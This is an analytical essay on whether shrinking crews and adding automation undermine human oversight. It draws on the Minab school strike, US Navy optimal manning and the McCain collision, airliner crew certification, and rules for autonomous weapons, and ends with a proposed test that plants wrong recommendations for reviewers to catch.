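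Outlook India reported in September, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Sankar also rejected the idea that AI picks targets, describing targeting as a process. Maven used Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, and Sankar said in October that other companies' models had replaced Claude.

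Amodei may well be right about the final decision, but that is not very reassuring here. Someone with full authority to reject the strike could have read that the building belonged to a naval base, seen no reason to object, and approved it. A second approver looking at the same screen would probably have agreed. The information they needed was on public maps and, if The Decoder is right, in a note in the military's own systems. Looking up one address takes a minute or two, which is feasible for a doubtful target but not for every target at 80 an hour.

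Large staffs without this software have made similar mistakes. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with a 2015 attack on a hospital in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. According to ProPublica, a US investigation of the hospital attack found that several human and system errors had led the crew to mistake the building for a Taliban target. More people would not necessarily have saved the school. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies the way militaries already work.

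### Cuts to the people who check for civilians

After the 2021 strike, the Pentagon began hiring people to challenge such assumptions, as part of a programme to reduce civilian harm that had about 200 staff. ProPublica reports that the staff would normally have begun work on a possible Iran campaign months ahead. They would have mapped where civilians lived and moved, and updated the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not attack. It is not publicly known whether the Minab school was on that list.

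The Trump administration cut most of these posts in 2025. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the programme was gone. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, went from ten advisers to one, then refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the war. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also dismissed the military's most senior lawyers in February 2025. The figures for the programme come from people who lost their jobs or opposed the cuts, and the Pentagon did not respond to ProPublica's questions.

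If Central Command's team had spent a month, or 160 working hours each, reviewing 1,000 planned targets, ten advisers would have had a combined 96 minutes per target, and a single adviser would have had less than ten. Ten minutes is enough to look at a map, but probably not to resolve a discrepancy between the map and a military database. Even the full team might not have saved the school, because it might have trusted the same database or failed to persuade commanders. Critics of the programme also argued that the laws of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders slower to act. But this kind of review takes place before a war starts, when delay does the least harm, so it seems a poor place to cut staff.

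Software might make up for some of the lost posts. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatches to a person. Such a check would probably have flagged the Minab school. The number of reviewers needed would depend on the share of targets flagged. If the check had flagged 2% of the 13,000 targets in Iran, there would have been about seven cases a day over the 38 days, and one adviser could have spent an hour on each. At 20%, there would have been about 68 cases a day, and spending an hour on each would have required the original team of ten.

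## What lasting staff cuts do to skill and fatigue: warship manning since 2001

The Aegis experiments were short, but a warship's crew may spend eight months at sea, and it has to repair the ship, train new arrivals and sleep as well as fight. People can make up for missing colleagues for an hour or two by working harder, but learning how doing so every day affects the crew and the ship takes much longer. The US Navy has the best record of these effects because it cut the crews of dozens of ships in the 2000s and later restored some of the positions.

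### Optimal manning

In October 2001 the Navy began a policy it called optimal manning, with trials on the cruiser USS Mobile Bay and the destroyer USS Milius. The Navy studied the work on both ships, merged some watch posts and stopped posting lookouts on each side of the ship in ordinary conditions at sea, according to *Military Readiness* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In March 2004 the Navy applied the results to its other cruisers and destroyers.

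| Average enlisted crew per ship | Cruiser, 2001 | Cruiser, 2009 | Destroyer, 2001 | Destroyer, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the Navy calculated it needed | 383 | 301 | 324 | 259 |
| Posts it funded | 345 | 295 | 292 | 251 |
| Sailors assigned | 342 | 291 | 290 | 240 |

Only part of the cut came from changing the work. In February 2002 the Navy also changed the formula that converts hours of work into posts. It raised the hours of work in each sailor's standard week from 67 to 70 and lowered the allowance for fatigue, interruptions and other delays from 20% to between 2% and 8%.

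Suppose a ship has 5,600 hours of basic work a week. Under the old rules, the 20% allowance raises this to 6,720 hours, enough work for 100 sailors. With a 5% allowance and a 70-hour week, the same work needs 84. The calculation removes 16 posts even though the ship has no new machines and no fewer tasks. This example leaves out a separate allowance for fetching tools and manuals, which the Navy also halved.

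GAO found no job analysis or engineering study behind these changes. Navy officials said that ships had always sailed with fewer people than the formula required, so they had adjusted the formula to match the number of funded posts. They also cited a 2001 study to support a longer working week, but it covered only one ship and included a warning against applying its findings to others. The fact that cruisers managed with 342 sailors was a reason to suspect that 383 was too many, but it wasn't proof, because a crew can appear to manage for years by postponing repairs.

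The Navy also assumed that crews work less in port than at sea, so it measured only the work at sea. Sailors on the 11 ships that GAO visited said their work in port was growing. New antiterrorism rules required more guards. While the Navy was cutting crews, it was also cutting staff at the repair centres ashore, which were passing jobs back to the ships. Many sailors were also away on leave or courses while their ships were in port.

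### Repairs and their cost

The early evidence of harm was inconclusive. GAO found no clear trend in serious accidents between 2001 and 2009. Inspectors judged one ship unfit for sustained combat in 59 inspections of cruisers and destroyers from 2003 to 2007, and they judged six unfit in 26 inspections over the next two years. GAO thought these numbers were too small to establish a trend. The increase is unlikely to be chance alone, but crew size was not the only thing that had changed. The inspections may also have made the ships look better than they were, because crews said they now needed help from other ships and from shore to prepare for them, which they used to do alone.

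In 2010 the Navy concluded that optimal manning had harmed its ships' readiness and began to restore crews, according to GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017). GAO's *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), presented to the Senate, compared annual costs per ship at the start of the policy and in 2015. The average cruiser cost $0.7 million less for personnel in 2015 but $12.7 million more for maintenance. The average destroyer cost $0.6 million less for personnel and $9.3 million more for maintenance.

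Smaller crews may not have caused all of this increase. Navy officials also blamed longer deployments, and GAO did not separate the effects. By 2015 the Navy had also refilled some posts, which reduced the savings. But even if smaller crews caused only a tenth of the extra maintenance cost, they lost the Navy money on cruisers and destroyers. On aircraft carriers, the Navy saved $14.6 million on personnel and spent $41 million more on maintenance, so smaller crews lost money there only if they caused more than a third of the extra maintenance cost.

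### The Littoral Combat Ship

Optimal manning removed people from ships designed for larger crews, but the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) was a new design, built to operate near coasts. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) lists a minimal crew among the ideas meant to make it cheap to run. The Navy wanted a core crew of 15 to 50, or 75 to 110 people including specialists for whatever mission equipment the ship carried. The first ships had a core crew of 40. An early Pentagon test report, *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, had advised the Navy to pay particular attention to whether the crew was large enough.

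An internal Navy study found that the crew of 40 was overtaxed in port and exhausted at sea, according to MarineLink's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews*. Vice Admiral Tom Copeman, then head of the surface forces, said that some of the automation meant to reduce work on the first ship, USS Freedom, had not operated as expected. The Navy had fixed some of it on later ships.

Commander Curt Renshaw, who led one of the two crews of USS Independence, was more positive. He told Fein of Defense Daily that his 40 sailors were well trained and meeting the challenges, and that the Navy had long known the workload would be very demanding. The second crew was there to relieve them. This is a sensible way to limit fatigue, but it meant the Navy needed 80 core sailors for a ship with 40 aboard.

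Before Freedom went to Singapore in 2013, the Navy raised its core crew to 50. Maritime Professional's *Fatigue Afflicts US Navy LCS Crews* reports that, according to Copeman, the Navy added 20 bunks to the ship. The Dragon's Tales (2014), a blog, reproduces an account of GAO's findings from that deployment. The crew slept about six hours a day, compared with the Navy's standard of eight, and engineers slept even less, despite extensive help from contractors and a fixed schedule of monthly returns to Singapore that limited how far the ship could go. Fifty was also the most the ship could accommodate, which suggests that a navy may find it hard to enlarge the crew of a ship designed for very few people.

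In 2016 the Navy dropped its plan to switch each Littoral Combat Ship between missions. It gave each ship a single mission and a significantly larger crew, according to *Overhaul of Littoral Combat Ship Program Likely to Increase Risks and Costs* by POGO, a campaign group that had long criticised the programme. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) found that the fleet still had not demonstrated the capabilities it needed. However, the ships also had unreliable machinery and late mission equipment. Their record is good evidence against removing sailors before the automation works, but weaker evidence against small crews on reliable ships.

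### Working hours and sleep

A 2014 Navy study found that sailors were on duty 108 hours a week, including 90 hours of productive work. The Navy's standard was 81 hours on duty, including 70 of productive work. Sailors' actual schedule left them about eight and a half hours a day for sleep and everything else. According to Pendleton, they had less time to sleep than the standard allowed.

*SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors* (2017) reports that Richard Spencer, the Navy's civilian head, called the study self-reported, with "very little science to it", and believed it had counted meals as work. That is a fair objection to one study, but later surveys also found very little sleep. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) estimated from the answers of 143 recently deployed officers that 14% slept at least seven hours a day and 67% slept five or less. The Navy's 2020 survey, with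 more than 10,000 responses, found an average of 5.4 hours.

GAO noted that in March 2023 the Navy reported an average of 5.25 hours of sleep, although its policy was to make 7.5 hours available. The survey was voluntary, and GAO puts the completion rate at 43%. Exhausted sailors may have been more eager to answer, or too busy to do so. All these figures are self-reported, but it would be surprising if such similar results all came from exaggeration.

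Better watch schedules have not solved the problem of fatigue. GAO estimated that nearly 90% of officers had a schedule designed to let them sleep at the same time every day. The most common pattern, three hours on watch and nine off, requires four qualified people for each post, each standing watch for six hours a day. If one leaves, the other three must each stand watch for eight hours, and if two leave, the other two must each do 12. They also have maintenance, meetings and training. Most officers said work requirements and crew shortages kept them from managing fatigue.

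Someone supervising a decision aid can stay at the console and answer every prompt, yet be too tired to question what it shows. According to Navy policy, people's performance and decision-making fall to 75% of normal or less after 18 hours awake. Lack of sleep also reduces vigilance and the ability to do complex mental work. The officers in GAO's survey said they rarely if ever neglected their duties on watch, but 84% thought that fatigue sometimes or often affected the ship's operations.

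The Navy has since corrected much of its formula. New workload studies raised the official crew requirement by 32 people for a destroyer and 27 for a cruiser, but the Navy has struggled to fill the posts. Surface ships' average shortfall of enlisted sailors, relative to the number needed, grew from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020. The average destroyer was 48 sailors short in August 2020. Perhaps two-thirds of that shortfall came from the higher requirement, which corrected an earlier underestimate, so conditions aboard did not deteriorate as much as the figures suggest.

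The Navy was still short of sailors in November 2023, when it had 70,705 enlisted sailors for its carriers, surface ships and submarines, 13,674 (16%) fewer than it said it needed, according to The Columbian's *Sailor shortage is undermining Navy's ability to keep ships combat ready*. The number of outstanding repairs that limited what ships could do rose that year from about 8,500 to 9,000, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy's Manning Shortage is Hurting Underway Maintenance*. In GAO's *Navy Readiness*, a survey published in September 2024, 63% of executive officers (each ship's second-in-command) said their crew numbers made repairs at sea moderately to extremely difficult. The Navy was still short of sailors at sea in December 2025, despite better recruiting.

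The most recent large study of sailors' fatigue came out in July 2026. Seck (2026), in *These Navy ships have the most sailor burnout, study finds*, reports that nearly 16,000 sailors rated their job stress at an average of 3.77 out of five and their burnout at 2.66, and reported about 14 days of poor mental health a month. The answers date from 2021 to 2024, so they do not show whether the recruits of the past two years have made life easier. The averages also do not show how much of the stress came from small crews.

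### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was in busy waters near Singapore. The helmsman was controlling both the steering and the engines. At 5:19 a.m. the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble doing both while correcting for the current. The captain ordered a second sailor, at a console called the lee helm, to take over the throttles, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

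Using touchscreen consoles, the sailors accidentally transferred the steering to the lee helm as well. They also unlinked the throttles for the two propellers. The helmsman could not steer and thought the steering had failed, but it was still available from other stations. The propellers were now pushing unequally, which helped turn the ship, and a brief rudder movement from the emergency steering position then added to the turn. The destroyer crossed the path of the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died in the collision.

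The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew had been steering in a backup manual mode. Its report, *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*, explains that this removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering control, and that changing the controls so close to other ships increased the risk.

The captain had assigned a second person to the task, which was a reasonable way to reduce the helmsman's workload, but it helped little because the sailors did not understand the console or the required handover well enough. The Navy's investigation found that some of those at the controls were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a different steering system, and had not had enough training on the McCain's.

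The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. The bridge team had also lost track of the situation and failed to follow the procedure for lost steering, which included warning nearby ships.

The design of the bridge controls made these mistakes easier. Naval Technology reports that an investigation found the controls "unnecessarily complex", and that the Navy had largely left bridge design to shipbuilders. In a Navy survey after the accident, sailors preferred physical throttles. The Navy decided to start replacing the touchscreen throttles in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers*.

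Fatigue was another factor. According to GAO, the NTSB found that bridge crews in both of that summer's fatal destroyer collisions had slept little or not at all the night before, which impaired their awareness and ability to react.

The evidence about crew numbers is less direct. The NTSB did not mention them in its statement of probable cause, but GAO later reported that crew shortages contributed to both collisions. These findings are compatible if the shortage made sailors more tired and left the ship dependent on borrowed ones. Still, nobody has shown that a full crew with the same consoles and training would have avoided the tanker.

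USS Fitzgerald, the other destroyer, had hit the merchant ship ACX Crystal off Japan two months earlier, killing seven sailors. There was no similar confusion over the steering. According to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), the Navy blamed an accumulation of smaller errors. The watch teams disregarded basic practices for tracking nearby ships, leaders failed to follow protocols, and the ship's three most senior leaders were absent.

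Both destroyers were based in Japan, where the Navy's schedule set aside no time for training. Pendleton reports that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews there had expired by June 2017, up from 7% in January 2015. Extra sailors might have allowed more rest and some training between tasks, but the crews would still have needed time away from operations to renew the expired certifications.

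### How small crews lose expertise

A navy also trains its future experts in junior posts. Suppose it needs ten new senior technicians a year, and one in five junior sailors stays long enough to become one. It must then take on 50 juniors a year. If it cuts that to 40, it will eventually have only eight new senior technicians a year, but the shortage may not appear for a decade. By then the navy cannot fix it quickly, because it has few ways to hire someone with ten years' experience at sea.

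Retired Navy captain John Cordle said in Stars and Stripes' *Navy needs to be more analytical, honest about personnel needs, experts say* that the gap left by about four years of deep cuts could be "working its way through the ranks". He gave no figures for the missing experts.

Crew cuts also made it harder to train the remaining junior sailors. In 2003 the Navy replaced a six-month course for new officers with six computer discs to study aboard ship, followed later by three weeks of classes. It estimated that this saved about $50 million a year. It also moved much of its training for enlisted sailors to computers. Leaders on the 11 ships told GAO that these newcomers needed more teaching aboard, while smaller crews had fewer people to provide it. Many senior sailors said they had to supervise or do jobs that junior sailors had once done alone. The Army had also shortened training for Patriot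 crews while relying more on automation.

One group of engineering students took a new, shorter course that combined computer lessons with classroom teaching and retained more knowledge than students on the old course. But the Navy ran this comparison only once and did not test the students again after they joined their ships. The complaints were largely about practical skill. One officer compared the computer lessons to learning car repair from the internet without touching a car.

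The cut in lookouts may have had a similar effect. Junior sailors who serve as lookouts practice judging other ships by eye. They also give the bridge information that doesn't depend on its radar and software.

Small crews have little cover when someone is ill or on loan to another ship. CSBA's *No rest for the weary* reports that Jan van Tol, who commanded several US warships, kept understudies in training for each watch position so that he never depended on a few people. This takes spare people and time. Without them, the best sailors do the extra work, and the crew has to replace its most experienced members when they leave. One sailor told GAO that such people burn out from "taking up the slack" and leave for better jobs, according to Navy Times' *How a sailor shortage is crippling ship maintenance at sea* (2024).

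Headcounts can hide this loss. In 2018 Pendleton warned that the Navy's methods for tracking crews did not account for experience and might count sailors who were unavailable for duty, according to Navy Times' *Navy improving 7th Fleet but sailors work 100 hour weeks lack sleep* (2018). GAO later found the data still unreliable, partly because of how the Navy calculates sailors' skills, according to WorldPorts' *GAO urges U.S. Navy to improve ship crewing data management*.

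Automation can weaken skill even if nobody leaves. The clearest measurements come from outside navies. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan its instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

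Doctors may become worse at finding growths on their own after working with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the AI arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared in experienced doctors within a few months.

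These results are worrying because the skills that suffered in both studies were mostly noticing and judging, which the veto depends on. A crew could preserve these skills by regularly working without the software, but this takes longer and needs more people on watch, so small crews will find it hardest to fit in.

### Navies that sail with small crews today

Japan's Mogami-class frigates, in service since 2022, are probably the best current argument for small crews. Each has about 90 sailors, far fewer than most warships of its size. Their designers brought much of the fighting, navigation and engine control into one operations room, so the crew has fewer separate spaces to staff. Japan also has too few recruits, so it may have to choose between small crews and fewer ships. Australia chose an upgraded version in 2025, partly because of its small crew.

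This approach avoids some of the US Navy's mistakes. Japan designed the ship and its crew together instead of removing people from an older ship. The Japanese ship's crew of 90 is also less radical than the LCS's core crew of 40, and is within the 75 to 110 people the US Navy first planned for an LCS with its mission specialists. The Aegis experiments support the idea that better consoles and a better division of work can replace some operators.

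The Royal Navy is also moving to smaller crews. Its new Type 31 frigates need a crew of roughly 100, compared with about 180 on the older Type 23s. It also plans uncrewed or lightly crewed vessels that would carry sensors and missiles alongside its frigates. These are mostly plans, so they reflect the Royal Navy's expectations rather than results.

The Mogami class shows that a modern frigate can go to sea with 90 people, but there is little public evidence about how much the crew sleep, how many repairs they postpone or how much work contractors do for them. Australia's order shows that another navy has confidence in the design, but not how the crew would cope after weeks of fighting, with some members injured and others repairing damage.

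The oldest ships in the Japanese class are less than five years old. The US Navy extended optimal manning to its cruisers and destroyers in 2004, and failed inspections did not rise until 2008. If small crews are slowly wearing out the Japanese ships or their sailors, the signs may only now be starting to appear.

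## How the smallest permitted crew is decided

A navy can decide how many sailors a ship needs, but an airliner manufacturer has to convince a regulator before its aircraft can carry passengers with a smaller crew. Rules for weapons usually require human judgement without specifying how many people must exercise it or how much time they should have to do so.

### Certifying an airliner's crew

In the US, 14 CFR 25.1523, *Minimum flight crew* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014), requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation", considering each member's workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying involved. An appendix, *Criteria for determining minimum flight crew*, lists six functions the crew must cover: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and other systems, and making command decisions. It also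 lists factors that affect workload, such as the urgency of procedures, the effort of diagnosing a fault and the chance that a pilot becomes incapacitated.

The certification rule does not specify a crew size, but a separate operating rule requires US airlines to have at least two pilots on large aircraft. A manufacturer that wanted to sell a one-pilot airliner would also need the regulator to change that operating rule.

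The manufacturer proposes a crew size and has to show that it is large enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how in *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), guidance it still lists as active. Engineers can start with a timeline analysis, which divides the time a pilot's tasks take by the time available. If a pilot has 60 seconds before a turn and 45 seconds of work to do, workload is 75%. The guidance sets no pass mark, so engineers compare the result with that of an aircraft already in service.

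Pilots then fly the aircraft on realistic routes, including at night, in bad weather and at busy airports, and work days as long as the rules allow. Some flights begin with equipment out of order, and evaluators then simulate further failures. The tests must also show that the remaining crew can land safely if one member becomes incapacitated at any point. The FAA strongly recommends using some ordinary airline pilots as well as test pilots. Observers record errors and missed communications, and the pilots rate their workload against that of a familiar aircraft. The certification team must agree that suitably trained pilots can do all the work.

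This process is much more thorough than the Navy's change of formula in 2002. It also addresses underload, since the FAA wants each crew member's tasks to keep them continuously involved and aware. But the final judgement depends heavily on pilots' opinions. The tests include equipment failures, but under the guidance they need not include wrong advice from a system that seems to be working. The manufacturer has usually designed the cockpit around its chosen crew size before the tests begin. If the tests reveal a problem, the FAA expects a redesign or new procedures, and an extra crew member is unlikely.

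### Removing the flight engineer

The United States once used a simpler rule based on weight. From 1948, airliners certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds had to carry a flight engineer, who monitored the engines and other systems. Weight is easy to measure but is a poor guide to the crew's workload. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight rule with the workload criteria and approved the DC-9, a jet designed for two pilots who could both reach all the flight controls.

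Pilots' unions resisted two-person crews for years. In 1977, pilots at the Alaskan airline Wien went on strike over a plan to fly the Boeing 737 with two people. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) objected strongly when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9, for two pilots in 1980. President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981 after an agreement with the union averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981).

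The task force's three members were a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They held ten days of hearings and published their findings in July 1981. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) sets out the arguments for and against a third crew member. The unions said that a third person helped the pilots when they were unexpectedly busy, looked out for other aircraft, noticed mistakes and could help if a pilot fell ill. They also thought that automation was less reliable than manufacturers claimed. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had left the flight engineer with too little to do, and that a bored third person could distract the pilots. They also argued that the engineer had a poor view outside and that two people coordinated better than three.

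The task force compared accident rates on US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant, and most of it came from Boeing 747s, largely because turbulence had injured people aboard them. Among crew-related accidents, two-person crews had a lower rate per departure but a higher rate per hour. McLucas and colleagues preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports. They also read the investigators' files on the 74 crew-related accidents, but none of the investigations had considered crew size as a cause.

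Some other evidence favoured the unions. In voluntary safety reports, two-person crews probably strayed from their assigned altitude at a significantly higher rate than three-person crews. In the near-collisions that three-person crews reported avoiding because someone saw the other aircraft in time, the third person saw it first in 37% of cases. McLucas and colleagues gave this evidence little weight because they often had to infer crew size and nobody had verified the reports. They also noted that the altitude errors had not led to more accidents.

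They were less careful with a study of approach and landing accidents, in which the third crew member, the engineer, had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of 12 cases. Accident files leave out every flight on which the engineer's warning prevented an accident, so the study is weak evidence of how often engineers caught mistakes.

The task force unanimously concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third. It expected the same to be true of the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, if they passed certification. Instead, it recommended protecting pilots from distractions, improving their training and introducing electronic collision warnings.

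Two-pilot crews then became standard on new airliners, and flying became much safer. Even ALPA, in *Aviation's Safeguard*, describes recent decades as the safest period in commercial passenger aviation. This is strong evidence that airlines could remove the engineer without making flying dangerous. Engineers may still have contributed to safety, because improvements in collision warnings, other equipment and training over the same years could have offset their loss.

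### Whether the same reasoning supports one pilot

Supporters of solo cruise can point out that unions made many of the same objections in 1981. McLucas and colleagues noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to, which is a reason not to treat today's preference for two pilots as decisive. Solo cruise is also a smaller step than flying whole trips with one pilot, because a second pilot remains aboard.

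But regulators had far better evidence in 1981 than they have now for single-pilot flight. Two-person jets had already made more than 19 million departures in the United States, whereas there is no comparable record of large jets flying passengers with one pilot at the controls for hours. Simulators cannot fill that gap, because even if 100 simulated flights all end safely, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million flights without an accident. A regulator therefore has to rely mainly on engineering analysis and on tests of particular dangers.

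Without the engineer, the crew still had two pilots, who could check each other. In the 51 airline cases of incapacitation mentioned earlier, the other pilot always recovered the aircraft. The FAA contrasts these with 262 cases in private and other non-airline flying, which led to 180 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. The certification rules do not forbid a single-pilot airliner, but the FAA cites this record as one reason it is reluctant to approve one.

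The usual certification method, comparing a new design with an earlier one, would also be weaker for solo cruise. Engineers could compare the DC-9-80 with its predecessor because automation had changed the number of tasks the pilots had but not the kind. The FAA warns that such comparisons are less useful when a new design greatly changes the level of automation or the pilots' duties. Solo cruise would change those duties, since the pilot would monitor the aircraft alone and have to decide when to wake a colleague.

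The engineer's removal is therefore good evidence that a crew can shrink when equipment takes over one member's tasks and two qualified people remain to check each other. It is much weaker evidence that a crew can shrink from two to one.

### Europe's equivalent level of safety

European rules require two pilots on every airline jet and on any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. To allow solo cruise, the European regulator, EASA, would need evidence that such flights would be as safe overall as today's two-pilot flights.

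This standard is broader than a workload limit because a manufacturer can offset new risks with new protections. To apply it, Zon and Roelen described how two pilots coordinate, control the aircraft, manage its route and handle problems, then considered how each task would change with one pilot asleep. Their baseline included the short naps pilots may already take. They found that the change would add work as well as remove one pilot's help. For example, the pilots would need a handover briefing before and after each solo period, and existing European rules do not specify what it should contain.

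The result of a safety comparison can depend on the baseline. Suppose solo cruise would cause two extra fatal accidents per 100 million flights, but new cockpit equipment would prevent three. The new arrangement would be safer than today's flights. But if the equipment worked as well with two pilots awake, keeping both awake would prevent the three accidents and avoid the two extra ones. If the baseline is today's aircraft, the manufacturer can use a safety improvement to justify a smaller crew. Comparing solo cruise with two pilots using the new equipment would show how much the smaller crew reduces safety.

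The burden of proof is on the companies that want the change. Zon and Roelen could not establish equivalence, so the two-pilot rule remains. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA will not reconsider until manufacturers have exhaustively tested systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide an automatic backup.

EASA no longer has a firm date for deciding on reduced-crew operations. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency had moved its target from 2027 to 2030. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) then listed the rulemaking as on hold at the end of October 2025, under a title that refers to "smart cockpits" rather than smaller crews. EASA has also been developing requirements for using the new technology in current operations, which would let airlines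 gain experience with it while two pilots are still at the controls.

### Rules for weapons

In US weapons policy, Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic testing and training, but it sets no crew size and no minimum time for a decision. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still treated the January 2023 version as current policy.

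The wording improves on the older demand for "positive human control" because judgement requires more than presence. Hawley thought officials often treated the older demand as met if someone was sitting at a Patriot console. But "appropriate" can mean different things for different weapons, and a commander who cuts a crew from three to two does not have to show that the remaining two can judge as well as three did. Flexibility is reasonable, because a fixed crew size that suits a targeting cell could be absurd for a gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles. Airliner certification is also flexible, but it requires the manufacturer to show that a particular crew is sufficient.

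UN talks on autonomous weapons have not set a minimum crew size either. In 2023, a group of government experts agreed on measures such as limiting what a weapon can target, where it operates and for how long, and giving operators appropriate training and instructions. The limits on operating time do not guarantee the operator any time to think. A 2025 negotiating draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

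The EU's AI Act sets a minimum number of people for one civilian use of AI, identifying someone remotely, for example by matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have each verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest.

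The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so an army could act on a similar match after one person's review, or none, unless other rules prevented it. Requiring two people to verify each match separately is sensible, because a second checker may add little when the two rely on each other. But both could still compare the same two photographs and make the same mistake.

### Proposals to certify oversight before purchase

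ARI's paper proposes that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. ARI bases the figure partly on research into how quickly drivers of automated cars understand a traffic scene. It argues that people understand almost nothing useful in under three seconds and gain little after about seven.

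Five seconds seems far too short for most decisions about targets. A weapons operator may have to call headquarters or consult a map, whereas a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen. ARI itself argues that a Patriot operator with ten seconds or less could not process a recommendation and override it. It defends five seconds as a bare minimum that does not guarantee meaningful oversight.

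A limit for each attack also does not account for how many attacks one person supervises. If 12 recommendations arrive together, each with a five-second countdown, one operator has less than half a second for each. A rule that guaranteed five person-seconds per recommendation would force the military to add people or slow the software down. Neither version of the limit would affect a targeting officer who already has 45 seconds and must approve each strike.

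ARI's second proposal is more promising. Before winning a contract, a supplier would have to show that its AI met standards for reliability, human oversight and explainability. A document supplied with the system would list its training data, the known ways it fails, and where the military should not use it. ARI argues that many conditions for good oversight are already set by the time a system enters service, so buyers need to examine them earlier. That fits the history of the Littoral Combat Ship, which had little room for extra sailors when the first crews proved too small.

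As ARI describes it, the document covers the software but not how many people should supervise it, what training they need or how long they can work. Without those details, a military could buy a certified system and then halve the crew. A certificate could state the crew with which the system passed its test, as an airliner's flight manual does, and require a new test for a smaller crew. The certificate would also need updating, because software changes after purchase. McLucas and colleagues recommended in 1981 that the FAA develop procedures for monitoring such changes in aircraft.

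### A test that could settle disputes about staffing

A military could test directly whether a smaller crew still rejects bad recommendations. For example, to decide whether a crew of four could replace a crew of eight, evaluators would give both crews the same consoles and training, unlike in the Aegis trial, and secretly make a few of the software's recommendations wrong. Airport security services already do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

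Each planted error should conflict with information the crew could find in time, such as an aircraft's radio reply or a school on a public map. Otherwise people could fail the test for missing something they could not have known. Some errors should be omissions, in which the software fails to flag a real threat. The test should last as long as a real shift, with errors during quiet hours, in sudden bursts of work and just after a change of watch. Some shifts should include broken equipment or a missing crew member, as the FAA's test flights do.

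Evaluators would then count the wrong recommendations each crew rejected before the deadline and the right ones it rejected. They need both numbers because a crew that rejected everything would catch every planted error. The next table gives invented results for 20 eight-hour shifts with each crew. The software makes 400 recommendations a shift, of which four are wrong.

| Invented results | Crew of eight | Crew of four |
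|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected in time, out of 80 | 64 (80%) | 62 (78%) |
| The same for the last two hours of each shift, out of 20 | 16 (80%) | 11 (55%) |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 7,920 | 158 (2%) | 475 (6%) |

The smaller crew catches almost as many errors overall but rejects three times as many good recommendations and seems to do worse when tired. Commanders might respond by shortening its shifts to six hours. Covering a full day would then take 16 people in four crews of four, compared with 24 in three crews of eight. This could save a third of the posts instead of half, although the smaller crew's rejections of good recommendations might still rule it out.

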